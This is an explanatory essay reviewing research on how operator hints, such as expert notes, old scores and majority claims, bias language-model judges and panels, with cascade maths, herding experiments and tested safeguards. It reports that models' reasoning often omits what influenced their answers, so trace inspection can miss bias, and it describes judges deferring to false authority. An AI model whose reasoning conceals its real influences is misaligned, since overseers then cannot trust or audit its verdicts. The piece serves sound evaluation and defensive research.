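Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give a reader more to inspect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether these steps disclose what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though both models are now old.

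In 2026 Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on a judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They report finding no acknowledgment of the stated consequences in any of its 4,560 reasoning traces, and conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning cannot detect this kind of bias.

That conclusion rests on a keyword search of one model's traces. Such a search can miss paraphrases, but the bigger problem is that it found no matches in 4,560 traces. The list included everyday terms such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and many of the responses concerned dangerous chemicals and other harms. If one trace in a thousand had contained a listed word by accident, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. The detailed results for this model also contain only 3,460 verdicts under the three consequence prompts, not 4,560. The search may not have received the full reasoning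 text, for instance because the service returned it separately from the answer. The lack of matches is therefore weak evidence that the judge never mentioned the consequences.

Activations may reveal more than text. Xu and colleagues used them to predict whether an unfavourable change would lower a judge's score by at least a point. On three benchmarks kept out of training, the method ranked a randomly chosen affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, against 63% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing. The method requires access to the judge's internals, which operators who rent a judge through an online service usually lack.

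### People's awareness of their own bias

People's explanations have the same weakness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

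People notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves as less susceptible to a range of biases than the average American. Raters' confidence isn't a good warning sign either, since the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels reported more confidence in their answers. An operator who asks raters whether a hint affected them will therefore probably underestimate its influence.

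## How one hint can decide the verdicts of a whole panel

Operators often use several judges, hoping that a majority will outvote any one judge's mistakes. This works best when the judges make different mistakes, but a hint that every judge sees can push them all towards the same mistake.

How much damage the hint does depends partly on whether the judges see one another's verdicts. Judges who vote in sequence and read earlier verdicts can enter an information cascade, in which people or models stop using their own evidence because earlier signals outweigh it. Judges who vote separately can't start a cascade, but the hint can still shift their votes in the same direction.

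### Why careful judges ignore their own evidence

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a cascade can form even when everyone reasons correctly. Banerjee independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992).

Suppose several judges review, one after another, a safe answer from the heater company's chatbot. At first, they consider "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely. Each judge then forms a private view that has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each judge sees all earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

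Each private view that favours "safe" adds L = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the log-odds of "safe", and each one that favours "unsafe" subtracts L.

1. The first judge has nothing else to go on and follows their private view, so the verdict reveals it.
2. The second judge adds their own view to the first judge's. If the two views conflict, the total is zero, and the second judge breaks the tie by following their own view.
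3. If the first two verdicts were both "unsafe", the third judge starts from −2L. Even a private view that the answer is safe raises the total only to −L, so the third judge also says "unsafe".
4. The fourth judge knows that the third would have said "unsafe" either way, and learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth judge therefore also starts from −2L and says "unsafe", as does everyone afterwards.

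If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first. The process therefore repeats in pairs until two judges in a pair agree. For a private accuracy of q, the chance that they agree on the wrong verdict is

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − q)² / [q² + (1 − q)²].

With q at 70%, this is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. On average, only 3.4 judges contribute evidence before the cascade starts, however long the queue is. If the judges shared their evidence instead of only their verdicts, those in a long queue would almost certainly reach the right answer.

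The 16% chance of a wrong cascade depends on how judges break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' example, a tied judge tosses a coin, which makes the second verdict less informative and raises the chance to 25%.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes other ways in which Banerjee's model differs. People choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which pays off, and some have no private information. They can still settle on a wrong option, because copying someone who might be exactly right is more likely to pay off than choosing a nearby option.

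### Adding a hint that everyone sees

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this model to social media users who see the same AI prediction about whether a news story is true. An operator's hint has the same role, since every judge reads it before giving a verdict.

The judges attribute a reliability of α to the hint, so its weight is H = ln[α/(1 − α)]. If the hint wrongly says "unsafe", the first judge starts from −H instead of zero.

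When the judges believe the hint is more reliable than their own evidence, H is larger than L. The first judge then follows the hint whatever their private view, so the later judges learn nothing from that verdict. This leaves the second judge in the same position as the first, and likewise each judge after that, so they all repeat the hint.

When the judges believe the hint is informative but less reliable than their own evidence, the first judge still follows their private view. There are then three possibilities:

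| Private views of the first judges | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The first is wrong and agrees with the hint | 30% | The total is −H − L, and everyone afterwards says "unsafe" |
| The first two are right | 49% | The total is 2L − H, which is more than L, and everyone afterwards says "safe" |
| The first is right and the second is wrong | 21% | The two cancel, and the third judge starts from −H again |

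A single verdict that agrees with the hint is therefore enough to start a cascade, whereas a cascade against the hint needs two. Ignoring the cases that start again, the chance of a wrong cascade is

P(wrong cascade | wrong hint) = (1 − q) / (1 − q + q²),

which is 0.30/0.79, or 38%. The hint's believed reliability does not appear in the formula. Any value above 50% and below 70% gives the same result, because the hint only has to settle what would otherwise be ties.

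| What the judges see | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---|---|
| No hint, and tied judges follow their own view | 16% |
| No hint, and tied judges toss a coin | 25% |
| A right hint that they trust less than their own view | 11% |
| A wrong hint that they trust less than their own view | 38% |
| A wrong hint that they trust more than their own view | 100% |

If judges would otherwise follow their own view in a tie, a weakly trusted hint therefore does more harm when it is wrong than good when it is right. A hint that is right 60% of the time would raise the average chance of a wrong cascade from 16% to 22%, and only a hint that is right more than 84% of the time would lower it. But if tied judges would otherwise toss a coin, any weakly trusted hint that beats chance improves the result, because it breaks ties more accurately than the coin.

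These calculations use the reliability that judges attribute to the hint, which may be far from its true reliability. Lu and colleagues simulated people whose own judgement was right 70% of the time and who saw a signal that was right only 55% of the time. They settled on the right verdict about 77% of the time if they trusted the signal less than their own judgement, and about 55% of the time if they trusted it more. An operator who credits a poor hint to an expert could therefore make a panel less accurate by leading its members to trust the hint over their own judgement.

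### What a long run of agreement is worth

Someone who reads only the final record may greatly overestimate the evidence in a cascade. Suppose ten judges all follow a hint that is right 85% of the time. A reader who assumes that the judges decided independently, each with 70% accuracy, would calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1 that their verdict is right. The correct odds are less than 6 to 1, because the record contains no information beyond the hint.

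The same lack of evidence makes a cascade fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that new public information can break a cascade even if it is weaker than one person's private evidence. In their version, tied judges toss a coin. If each judge's private evidence is 70% accurate, a contrary hint that judges believe to be 57% reliable is enough to make the next judge use their own evidence again. If tied judges follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the hint has to seem more than 70% reliable. The number of verdicts since the cascade began doesn't matter in either version.

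A late hint can therefore help where an early one would have harmed. A hint given before the first verdict may stop judges from revealing what they know. Once a cascade has started, their verdicts no longer reveal what they know, so new information can't do that harm.

The order of the judges has a similar effect. If the first judge is known to be slightly more accurate than the rest, everyone copies that judge, and the panel is no more accurate than its first member. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, as some US Navy courts still do. An AI pipeline that sends its best model's verdict to weaker models for confirmation uses the opposite order.

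### Herding experiments with people

People form cascades, but they follow their own evidence more than they should in theory. According to the literature review by Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Through Imitation*, Anderson and Holt first documented cascades in the laboratory in 1997. Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of many such experiments found that participants followed their own evidence too often to maximize their earnings. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) used more data and a modified method and found a smaller effect. De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found that people overweight their own evidence only when it conflicts with what others did.

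This stubbornness may cost the individual money, but it benefits those who come later by revealing the person's private view, which copying would not do. The 38% figure for a weakly trusted wrong hint is therefore probably too high for people who rely heavily on their own judgement.

Seeing other people's verdicts can be useful even when they add no information. Agranov and colleagues had groups of eight guess over 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each ball drawn had a 60% chance of matching the majority colour. People who saw all the draws and everyone's past guesses were correct more often than people who saw only the draws. They relied on one another mainly when the draws were close to even, and both high and low scorers on an intelligence test benefited.

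Seeing other people's guesses also helped participants who saw only their own draws. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, which suggests that the extra members' evidence was largely lost.

The same review describes an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which people guessed four at a time. Each of the four had seen the same earlier guesses, so their agreement contained less information than it seemed to. Participants failed to correct for this and would have done much better by ignoring everyone else. Anyone who counts the votes of a panel whose members all read the same hint faces the same problem.

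Everyday judgments rarely have a correct answer to compare with, but researchers can run the same situation several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in their Music Lab experiment, where participants chose from 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Eight markets showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and one did not. The download counts made success more unequal and less predictable, since the same song could become a hit in one market and not in another. The effect was stronger when the page listed songs in order of popularity.

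Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that a single arbitrary positive rating could cause herding. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an operator's hint, because the experimenters gave the first rating regardless of the item's quality.

Groups of people who herd often correct themselves, though. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) divided each Music Lab market into an earlier and a later half. They compared the downloads in each half with those in the market without counts, which reflect people's independent tastes. The correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half in markets that showed counts without ranking the songs, and from 0.58 to 0.66 in markets that ranked them. The later half was closer to people's independent tastes in 15 of the 16 markets.

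### One AI prediction shown to many people

Lu and colleagues also tested their model on data from an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether news stories were true. The experiment had 480 sequences of 11 people each. Participants gave a first verdict, saw the final verdicts of those before them, and then gave their own final verdict. In a third of the sequences, participants saw no AI prediction. In the rest, they saw the same AI prediction either before or after their first verdict.

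The AI was right 75% of the time, while people in a pilot study were right only about 51.5% of the time without its help. Bayes' rule would give the AI's prediction about 18 times the weight of one person's view, so every participant should have followed it. Not all of them did, but the AI still influenced the outcome. When it was wrong, the groups that saw its prediction reached the right verdict well under half the time, while groups without it were right about 54% of the time.

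When people gave a first verdict before they saw the AI's prediction, they weighted the prediction about half as much as their own view (0.49, 95% interval 0.33 to 0.67). They gave it about as much weight as 3.5 earlier verdicts from other people. These ratios imply that an average participant would give up their own view only when the AI and about four other people disagreed with it. Rational judges with a weakly trusted hint would have done so when the AI and one other person disagreed.

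Participants varied widely around the average. About 46% gave their own view much more weight than the AI's. About 20% gave the AI's view at least as much weight as their own, so they would follow it even when first in the queue. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group. A few highly trusting people near the front can therefore start a cascade that the average participant would not.

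The AI's prediction seemed to be more influential when people saw it first. It then had as much influence as 6.1 earlier verdicts, compared with 3.5 when people saw it later. This difference matters for whether judges should record a verdict before they see a hint, but it does not directly measure how much more people trusted the AI, because the ratio would also rise if people who saw the prediction first paid less attention to one another. For those people, the AI's influence can't be compared directly with that of their own views, because the AI may already have influenced their first verdicts.

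Lu and colleagues simulated a remedy in which each person sees a separate AI prediction with independent errors. In a mixed group of trusting and sceptical people, this raised accuracy from 85% to 99% with an AI that was right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% with one that was right 60% of the time. The remedy would work less well with real AI systems, because their errors are far from independent.

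### Herding among language models

Hashemi and colleagues adapted Music Lab for language models. They generated titles and lyrics for 48 new songs and ran each of 13 models 12,960 times, for 168,480 runs in all. Each run, which they called an agent, had its own background and musical tastes. Each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics, and recommended any number of the four.

For each model, 1,440 agents worked without seeing anyone else's choices. The others were divided into 16 worlds of 720 agents, where each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already received. Half of these worlds also listed the songs in order of popularity. Every count started at zero, so earlier agents created the signal that later agents followed.

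Models generally herded more than people. The researchers measured how far the recommendations in each world differed from those of agents who worked alone. The models' average gap was about nine times the human one when songs were in random order and four times when they were in order of popularity. Reasoning models had much smaller gaps than other models. When songs were in order of popularity, GPT-5's gap was close to the human one, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as large.

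The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who worked alone did, in all 13 models when songs were ranked and in 12 of 13 when their order was random. An operator who controlled the first few recommendations could probably have strongly influenced the result.

The models' herding was also less likely to be corrected over time. With ranked songs, the correlation with independent tastes rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero, though longer runs might have shown a correction. Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index tended to depart less from independent tastes (the correlation was −0.85 with ranked songs and −0.55 without), and this trend may continue as models improve.

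The comparison with people is only approximate, because the Music Lab participants listened to songs, downloaded them, and chose how many to sample. Popularity is also a reasonable guide to what someone might enjoy. The experiment shows that early signals can sway a group of identical models on matters of taste, but it can't provide an error rate for factual verdicts, because none of its recommendations was right or wrong.

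Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, study tasks closer to judging, including detecting people who spread hate speech. They prove that a sequence of language-model agents will form a cascade, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations. However, in each agent a language model reads the text and a separate program applies Bayes' rule, so the proof does not show that language models would herd if they made the decisions themselves.

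### Do models recognise the experiment?

A model that recognises a famous experiment may produce the expected result for that reason alone. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and asked six current models to infer the purpose of each from its instructions. The models succeeded in 65% of cases overall, and in about 84% of cases for the 34 simulations about conformity and peer influence.

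The researchers also repeated an experiment in which a model read how many others had chosen each answer to a question and then decided whether to change its own. In their version, the model had to work out the others' opinions from a group discussion, and it changed its answer less often. The odds of a change were 1.54 times as high in the original, so if the model changed its answer 40% of the time there, it would do so about 30% of the time in the new version.

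Recognition may explain part of this drop, but the new format may too, because a conversation is a less direct signal than a count. A model that can name an experiment when asked also may not act on that knowledge at other times.

The objection is more serious for researchers who use models to simulate people than for those who study judge models. An operator's hint often has the same form as the signal in the original experiment, such as a line saying that three earlier reviewers marked an answer unsafe. If a judge follows that line because it resembles a psychology experiment, its verdict is still wrong. The judge's recognizing the experiment would make the results misleading only if judges behaved differently in real pipelines, which *The PIMMUR Principles* did not test.

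### Judges who vote separately

In most panels of judge models, the models vote at the same time and have no access to one another's verdicts, so they can't copy each other. They share only the task and the hint.

Suppose five judges each have a 70% chance of being right and make independent errors. Their majority is right if at least three of them are, which happens 84% of the time. If they all see a wrong hint with a harmful flip rate of 18%, between the rates of Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, each judge's accuracy falls to 0.70 × 0.82, or 57.4%, and the majority's accuracy falls to 64%. The panel loses 20 percentage points of accuracy, compared with less than 13 for each judge.

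| Harmful flip rate | One judge | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 11% | 62% | 72% | 78% |
| 18% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| 38% | 43% | 38% | 34% |

In the last row, the hint pushes individual accuracy below 50%. The majority is then less accurate than a single judge, and adding judges lowers its accuracy further. Judges who start at 70% accuracy fall below 50% once the harmful flip rate exceeds about 29%.

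The table assumes that only two verdicts are possible, that the hint is wrong on every item, and that all judges are equally accurate. It also assumes that the hint flips each judge's vote independently. If the hint instead flipped all the correct votes on 18% of the items and none on the others, the majority of five would still be right 69% of the time. The loss would be smaller, but the judges would be unanimously wrong on those items, so the operator would see no disagreement to suggest an error.

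### How many votes a panel really has

The most doubtful assumption is that judges make independent errors in the first place. Researchers measure the shortfall in effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The number of effective votes falls from the full number of judges when ρ is 0 to one when ρ is 1. For values in between, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as the panel grows.

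In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors would never raise that number above about 2.6.

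The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

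Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same datasets. The comparison favours people because the majority view of 100 human annotators determined the right answers, so a mistake most people shared would count as correct, while a different reading most models shared would count as an error. But the models' correlation was just as high (0.44) on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice does not come from that human majority.

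Choosing the best current models doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from a newer version of RewardBench.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
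| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges, which come from different companies, made fewer errors than the small models but shared more of them. Adding weaker models to the six frontier judges doubled the effective votes because the two groups made different mistakes. The three frontier judges on their own were still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel, so an operator who wants accurate verdicts should not choose a panel on effective votes alone.

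Asking one judge the same question several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that errors in repeated answers were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At those correlations, five answers are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes. For the smallest Qwen3 model, taking the majority of five answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

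Yang and colleagues also use a formula that predicts how often a correlated majority will be right. It treats each judge's chance of being right as varying from item to item, following a beta distribution with parameters

a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1),

where p is the average accuracy of one judge. The formula predicted the accuracy of their repeated votes to within 2 percentage points, while the assumption of independence was typically off by 8 or 9.

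By this formula, the heater company's panel of five judges, each with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.39 between them, reaches a right majority 73% of the time, not the 84% expected of independent judges. If a wrong hint flips 18% of their right votes and the correlation stays the same, this falls to 59%. That loss of 14 percentage points is only slightly larger than a single judge's. A panel of similar models loses less to a hint than a panel of independent judges because its extra judges had added little accuracy.

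None of these panels received hints, so their shared errors come from the models and the items. A hint may add little to the measured correlation. Suppose nine otherwise independent judges see a hint on every item, and the hint is correct half the time. An incorrect hint flips 18% of the votes that would have been correct, and a correct hint flips 18% of the votes that would have been wrong. Each judge's accuracy is then 57.4% on items with incorrect hints and 75.4% on items with correct hints. This difference produces an error correlation of only about 0.04, and the panel still has seven effective votes.

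A high count of effective votes therefore does not prove that a panel is resisting hints. In a related result, Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in one group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

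## Warnings, checklists and training that tell judges to resist hints

A panel offers little protection when every judge reads the same hint, so operators also try to make each judge more resistant. The simplest method is to leave the hint in the prompt and tell the judge to ignore it. Operators can also require the judge to cite evidence or review its own verdict, or give it extra training. These safeguards can fail because the judge still follows wrong hints or because it stops using correct ones.

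### Four safeguards for a tool-using judge

Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards against their false expert note, with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and pooled the results across their five datasets.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | Treat any earlier review or stated outcome as possibly unreliable, and decide from the evidence | 5% | 12% |
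| Learned skill | Follow short guidance distilled from the judge's past runs, such as "verify, don't trust" | 8% | 13% |
| Cited evidence | List the task's requirements, cite an observed fact for each, and pass the work only if every requirement has one | 16% | 19% |
| Second-pass check | Review each failing verdict without tools, and overturn it if it cites no specific observed failure | 16% | 29% |

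The starting rate of 18% is higher than the same judge's 11% in the main experiment, so these figures are best compared only with one another.

The safeguard that required the fewest resources worked best. Requiring cited evidence and adding a second-pass check both address missing evidence, but Sonnet 4.6 usually found the right answer and then deferred to the note. A judge that defers can often cite something specific, such as the missing Wikipedia link described earlier, and the second-pass check would let that verdict stand. The check also skips passing verdicts, so it cannot catch flawed work that passed partly because a note reported success.

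Brown and colleagues conclude that the effective safeguards cut helpful flips even more than harmful ones. This is true in percentage points, since the warning lowered the harmful rate by 13 points and the helpful rate by 18, but the warning removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%). They also conclude that no safeguard removes the bias. That is less certain for the warning, which left a harmful rate of 5%, because repeating the judgments alone might change about 4% of a judge's majority verdicts.

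They call these reductions an optimistic bound because they wrote the warning and the learned skill knowing that the hint would be an authority's verdict. The warning's phrase "any prior review or stated outcome" describes the test note almost exactly. An operator who had not anticipated this kind of hint would probably write a less effective warning. They tested only the judge that had deferred least, and did not test unseen kinds of hint, such as a stated consequence.

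### Why a warning can fail on a score and work on a label

Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. They compared this warning with an instruction to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. On one summary, neither instruction reduced the shift.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with an old score | Shift | Change per extra point in the old score |
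|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning raised the score both with and without metadata. Relative to each prompt's own baseline, the metadata still lowered the score by about as much as before. An operator who looked only at the scores with metadata would see a rise from 3.82 to 4.04, above the pass mark of 4, and might think that the warning had solved much of the problem.

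The same instructions gave different results on the company's compliance data, where every label shown to GPT-4.1 was wrong.

| Prompt | Accuracy on 219 items the old classifier got right: no label | With a wrong label | Accuracy on 222 items it got wrong: no label | With its wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Step by step | 68.0% | 62.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
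| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 22.5% |

On the 219 items, the warning removed the estimated loss of accuracy, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. On the other 222 items, wrong labels still lowered accuracy by 7 points with the warning. Across all 441 items, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 9.1 points under the standard prompt and by 3.6 with the warning.

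The last column of the first table suggests how both results can be true. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the old score was 1 or 3.9, but the metadata still lowered the new score. The warning may have stopped GPT-4.1 from using the hint's content without stopping it from becoming stricter towards revised work. Greater strictness lowers a numerical score directly but has less effect on a choice between three labels, where the main risk is copying the old label. This explanation rests on one summary and one company's data, and it does not account for the remaining loss on the 222 items.

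Kapetanovic and colleagues wrote their warning for the exact metadata they tested, so the experiment does not show how the warning would work against other hints.

### Proof before preference

Tapwal and colleagues tested a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference, which separates the evidence from the verdict:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of both summaries, and supports each note with a quotation. It gives no verdict yet.
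2. The notes are now locked. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only these notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge may cite only the locked notes to justify it.

The source labels stay visible, so they can still influence the notes. The researchers compared this protocol with a direct verdict and a prompt that listed the same four criteria but did not lock any evidence. The table gives the range across their five small judges.

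| Result | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Proof before preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71% to 84% | 82% to 94% |
| Ties with the "true" labels | 0% | 8% to 22% | 83% to 93% |
| Increase in choices of the summary labelled as a language model's | 29 to 49 points | 55 to 71 points | At most 1 point |
| Verdicts changed after a correction to the labels | 76% to 85% | 76% to 82% | 5% to 22% |

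Much of the protocol's stability comes from the judge calling ties. That was usually the right verdict here, since two people who each checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a useless judge that called every pair a tie would also be perfectly stable, so these results do not show whether the protocol helps a judge recognise a better summary when there is one.

The option to call a tie is only part of the explanation, however. Judges given only the criteria also called most pairs ties when they saw no labels, but picked a winner in most of those pairs once they saw the labels. This result and GPT-4.1's larger shift under step-by-step analysis suggest that asking for more reasoning can increase a hint's influence on the verdict.

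The protocol's instructions don't mention the source labels or uninformative badges used in the main tests, so the researchers did not tailor the instructions to a particular hint. When one summary was made longer or more confidently worded, the protocol also limited the effect to 2 points, though these changes alter the item itself. Expert notes and old scores would be a harder test. Brown and colleagues tried a similar cited-evidence checklist, which achieved little, perhaps because their judge could still consider the note when it reached its verdict.

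### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that need no training. One warns the judge about a named bias before it evaluates anything. The other, self-debiasing, asks the judge to look for that bias in its first verdict and then decide again. They also tested a detector, a separate model that other researchers had trained to find bias in verdicts.

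Self-debiasing raised performance in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. But only one of the seven biases, a claimed majority, involves an operator's hint. The others concern the order of the answers or features of the answers, such as length or invented citations. The table shows accuracy on 500 items with a claimed majority.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
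| Standard prompt | 95.4% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Warning about majority claims | 96.8% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| Self-debiasing | 97.4% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| Trained detector | 96.4% | 91.4% | 92.6% |

The gain of 2 percentage points for Opus 4.6 amounts to ten verdicts, and it depended on the prompt naming the bias to look for. When the prompt asked about "any systematic bias", self-debiasing left accuracy at 95.4%. When the prompt defined all seven biases without saying which applied, accuracy fell to 94.4%. The general prompts did help with several of the other biases.

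The detector's developers had trained it on four biases, including majority claims. On the three new biases, it made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases.

A warning before the verdict can work better than self-debiasing, in which the judge reviews its verdict afterwards. Invented citations led Opus 4.6 to 106 wrong verdicts, of which the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing only 28. In a typical failure of self-debiasing, the judge's review identified a citation as false but attributed the first verdict to the answer's relevance.

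Yin and colleagues did not measure whether either method makes judges reject majority claims that are correct.

### Training for the same answer with and without a hint

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a cue. In the notation used earlier, it pushes J(x, C + h) towards J(x, C). In one version, developers use the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue as the training target for the prompt with the cue, so they need no answer key. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the idea to sycophancy and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

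In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four such methods on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered multiple-choice questions and did not judge other systems' work. The only kind of hint they saw during training was a suggested answer placed before the question.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they had less effect on five kinds of hint that the models had not seen in training. Right suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the training goal, which a model can meet perfectly by ignoring every hint. Using the correct answers to choose training targets mostly weakened the training without making the models more selective.

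The position of the hint also mattered. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the following of wrong hints by less than a tenth, and another made Llama follow them more than it had before training. Training with hints in four different positions helped the models resist wrong hints at the end of the prompt, but they still resisted correct hints as well.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning. Their training prompts claimed that a majority favoured one answer, and the claim was right exactly half the time. The model received rewards for correct answers and a penalty for following a wrong claim, but no bonus for agreeing with a right one. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on new subjects.

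| Hint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Right majority claim | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Wrong majority claim | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Right authority claim | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Wrong authority claim | 73.1% | 75.6% |

Accuracy rose in every row, partly because the model became better at the questions themselves. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong hints is a clearer measure of the hints' influence. It narrowed from 13.7 points to 8.6 for majority claims but widened from 9.4 to 12.3 for authority claims, which the model had not seen in training, although the test had only 432 questions. Results on two other sets of questions were more encouraging. On medical exam questions, accuracy with a wrong authority claim rose from 41.5% to 50.5%, still 26 points below the trained model's accuracy without a hint.

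The balance of right and wrong hints in training mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on wrong majority claims, it kept more of its answers when a claim was wrong (84%, up from 64%) but fewer when the claim was right (71%, down from 90%). It had apparently learned to oppose the majority instead of ignoring it.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train judges, rewarding them for choosing the better answer even when the answers contain misleading features. Those features are part of the item being judged, so this training does not directly address operators' hints.

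Another approach changes a model's activations to remove the direction associated with agreeing with a user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried this on reward models. In one model, the harmful flip rate on a set of reasoning questions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but in another, the rate on mathematics questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

### Warnings and incentives for people

Kapetanovic and colleagues summarise research in which anchoring persisted even when people knew about it, had relevant expertise or had an incentive to be accurate. A warning could still reduce anchoring without eliminating it.

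More scepticism could lead both people and models to reject more correct answers. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures, although this does not show what a warning would do.

Raters may also fail to apply a warning to themselves, because people tend to think that they are less biased than others.

### When resistance costs more than it saves

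Whether a warning helps depends on how often the notes are right. The flip rates from Brown and colleagues allow a rough estimate, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of when notes raise accuracy. If p is the share of notes that are right, a the judge's accuracy without them, and b and h the helpful and harmful flip rates, the notes change accuracy by

(1 − a)pb − a(1 − p)h.

The table uses Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 74.7% and assumes that the warning does not change it.

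| Share of notes that are right | Change in accuracy without the warning | Change in accuracy with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.9 points | −0.3 points |
| 70% | +1.3 points | +1.0 points |
| 90% | +5.5 points | +2.4 points |

The warning improves accuracy when fewer than about 68% of the notes are right, and lowers it when more are. It suits an operator who suspects tampering or whose first screening is poor, but it would waste useful information from a reliable reviewer. Many of the flips to a correct verdict are lucky, but they still improve the final results.

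An operator who knows how often the reviewer has been right could tell the judge that rate instead of giving a general warning, since the models Shapira and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions took a source's stated accuracy into account.

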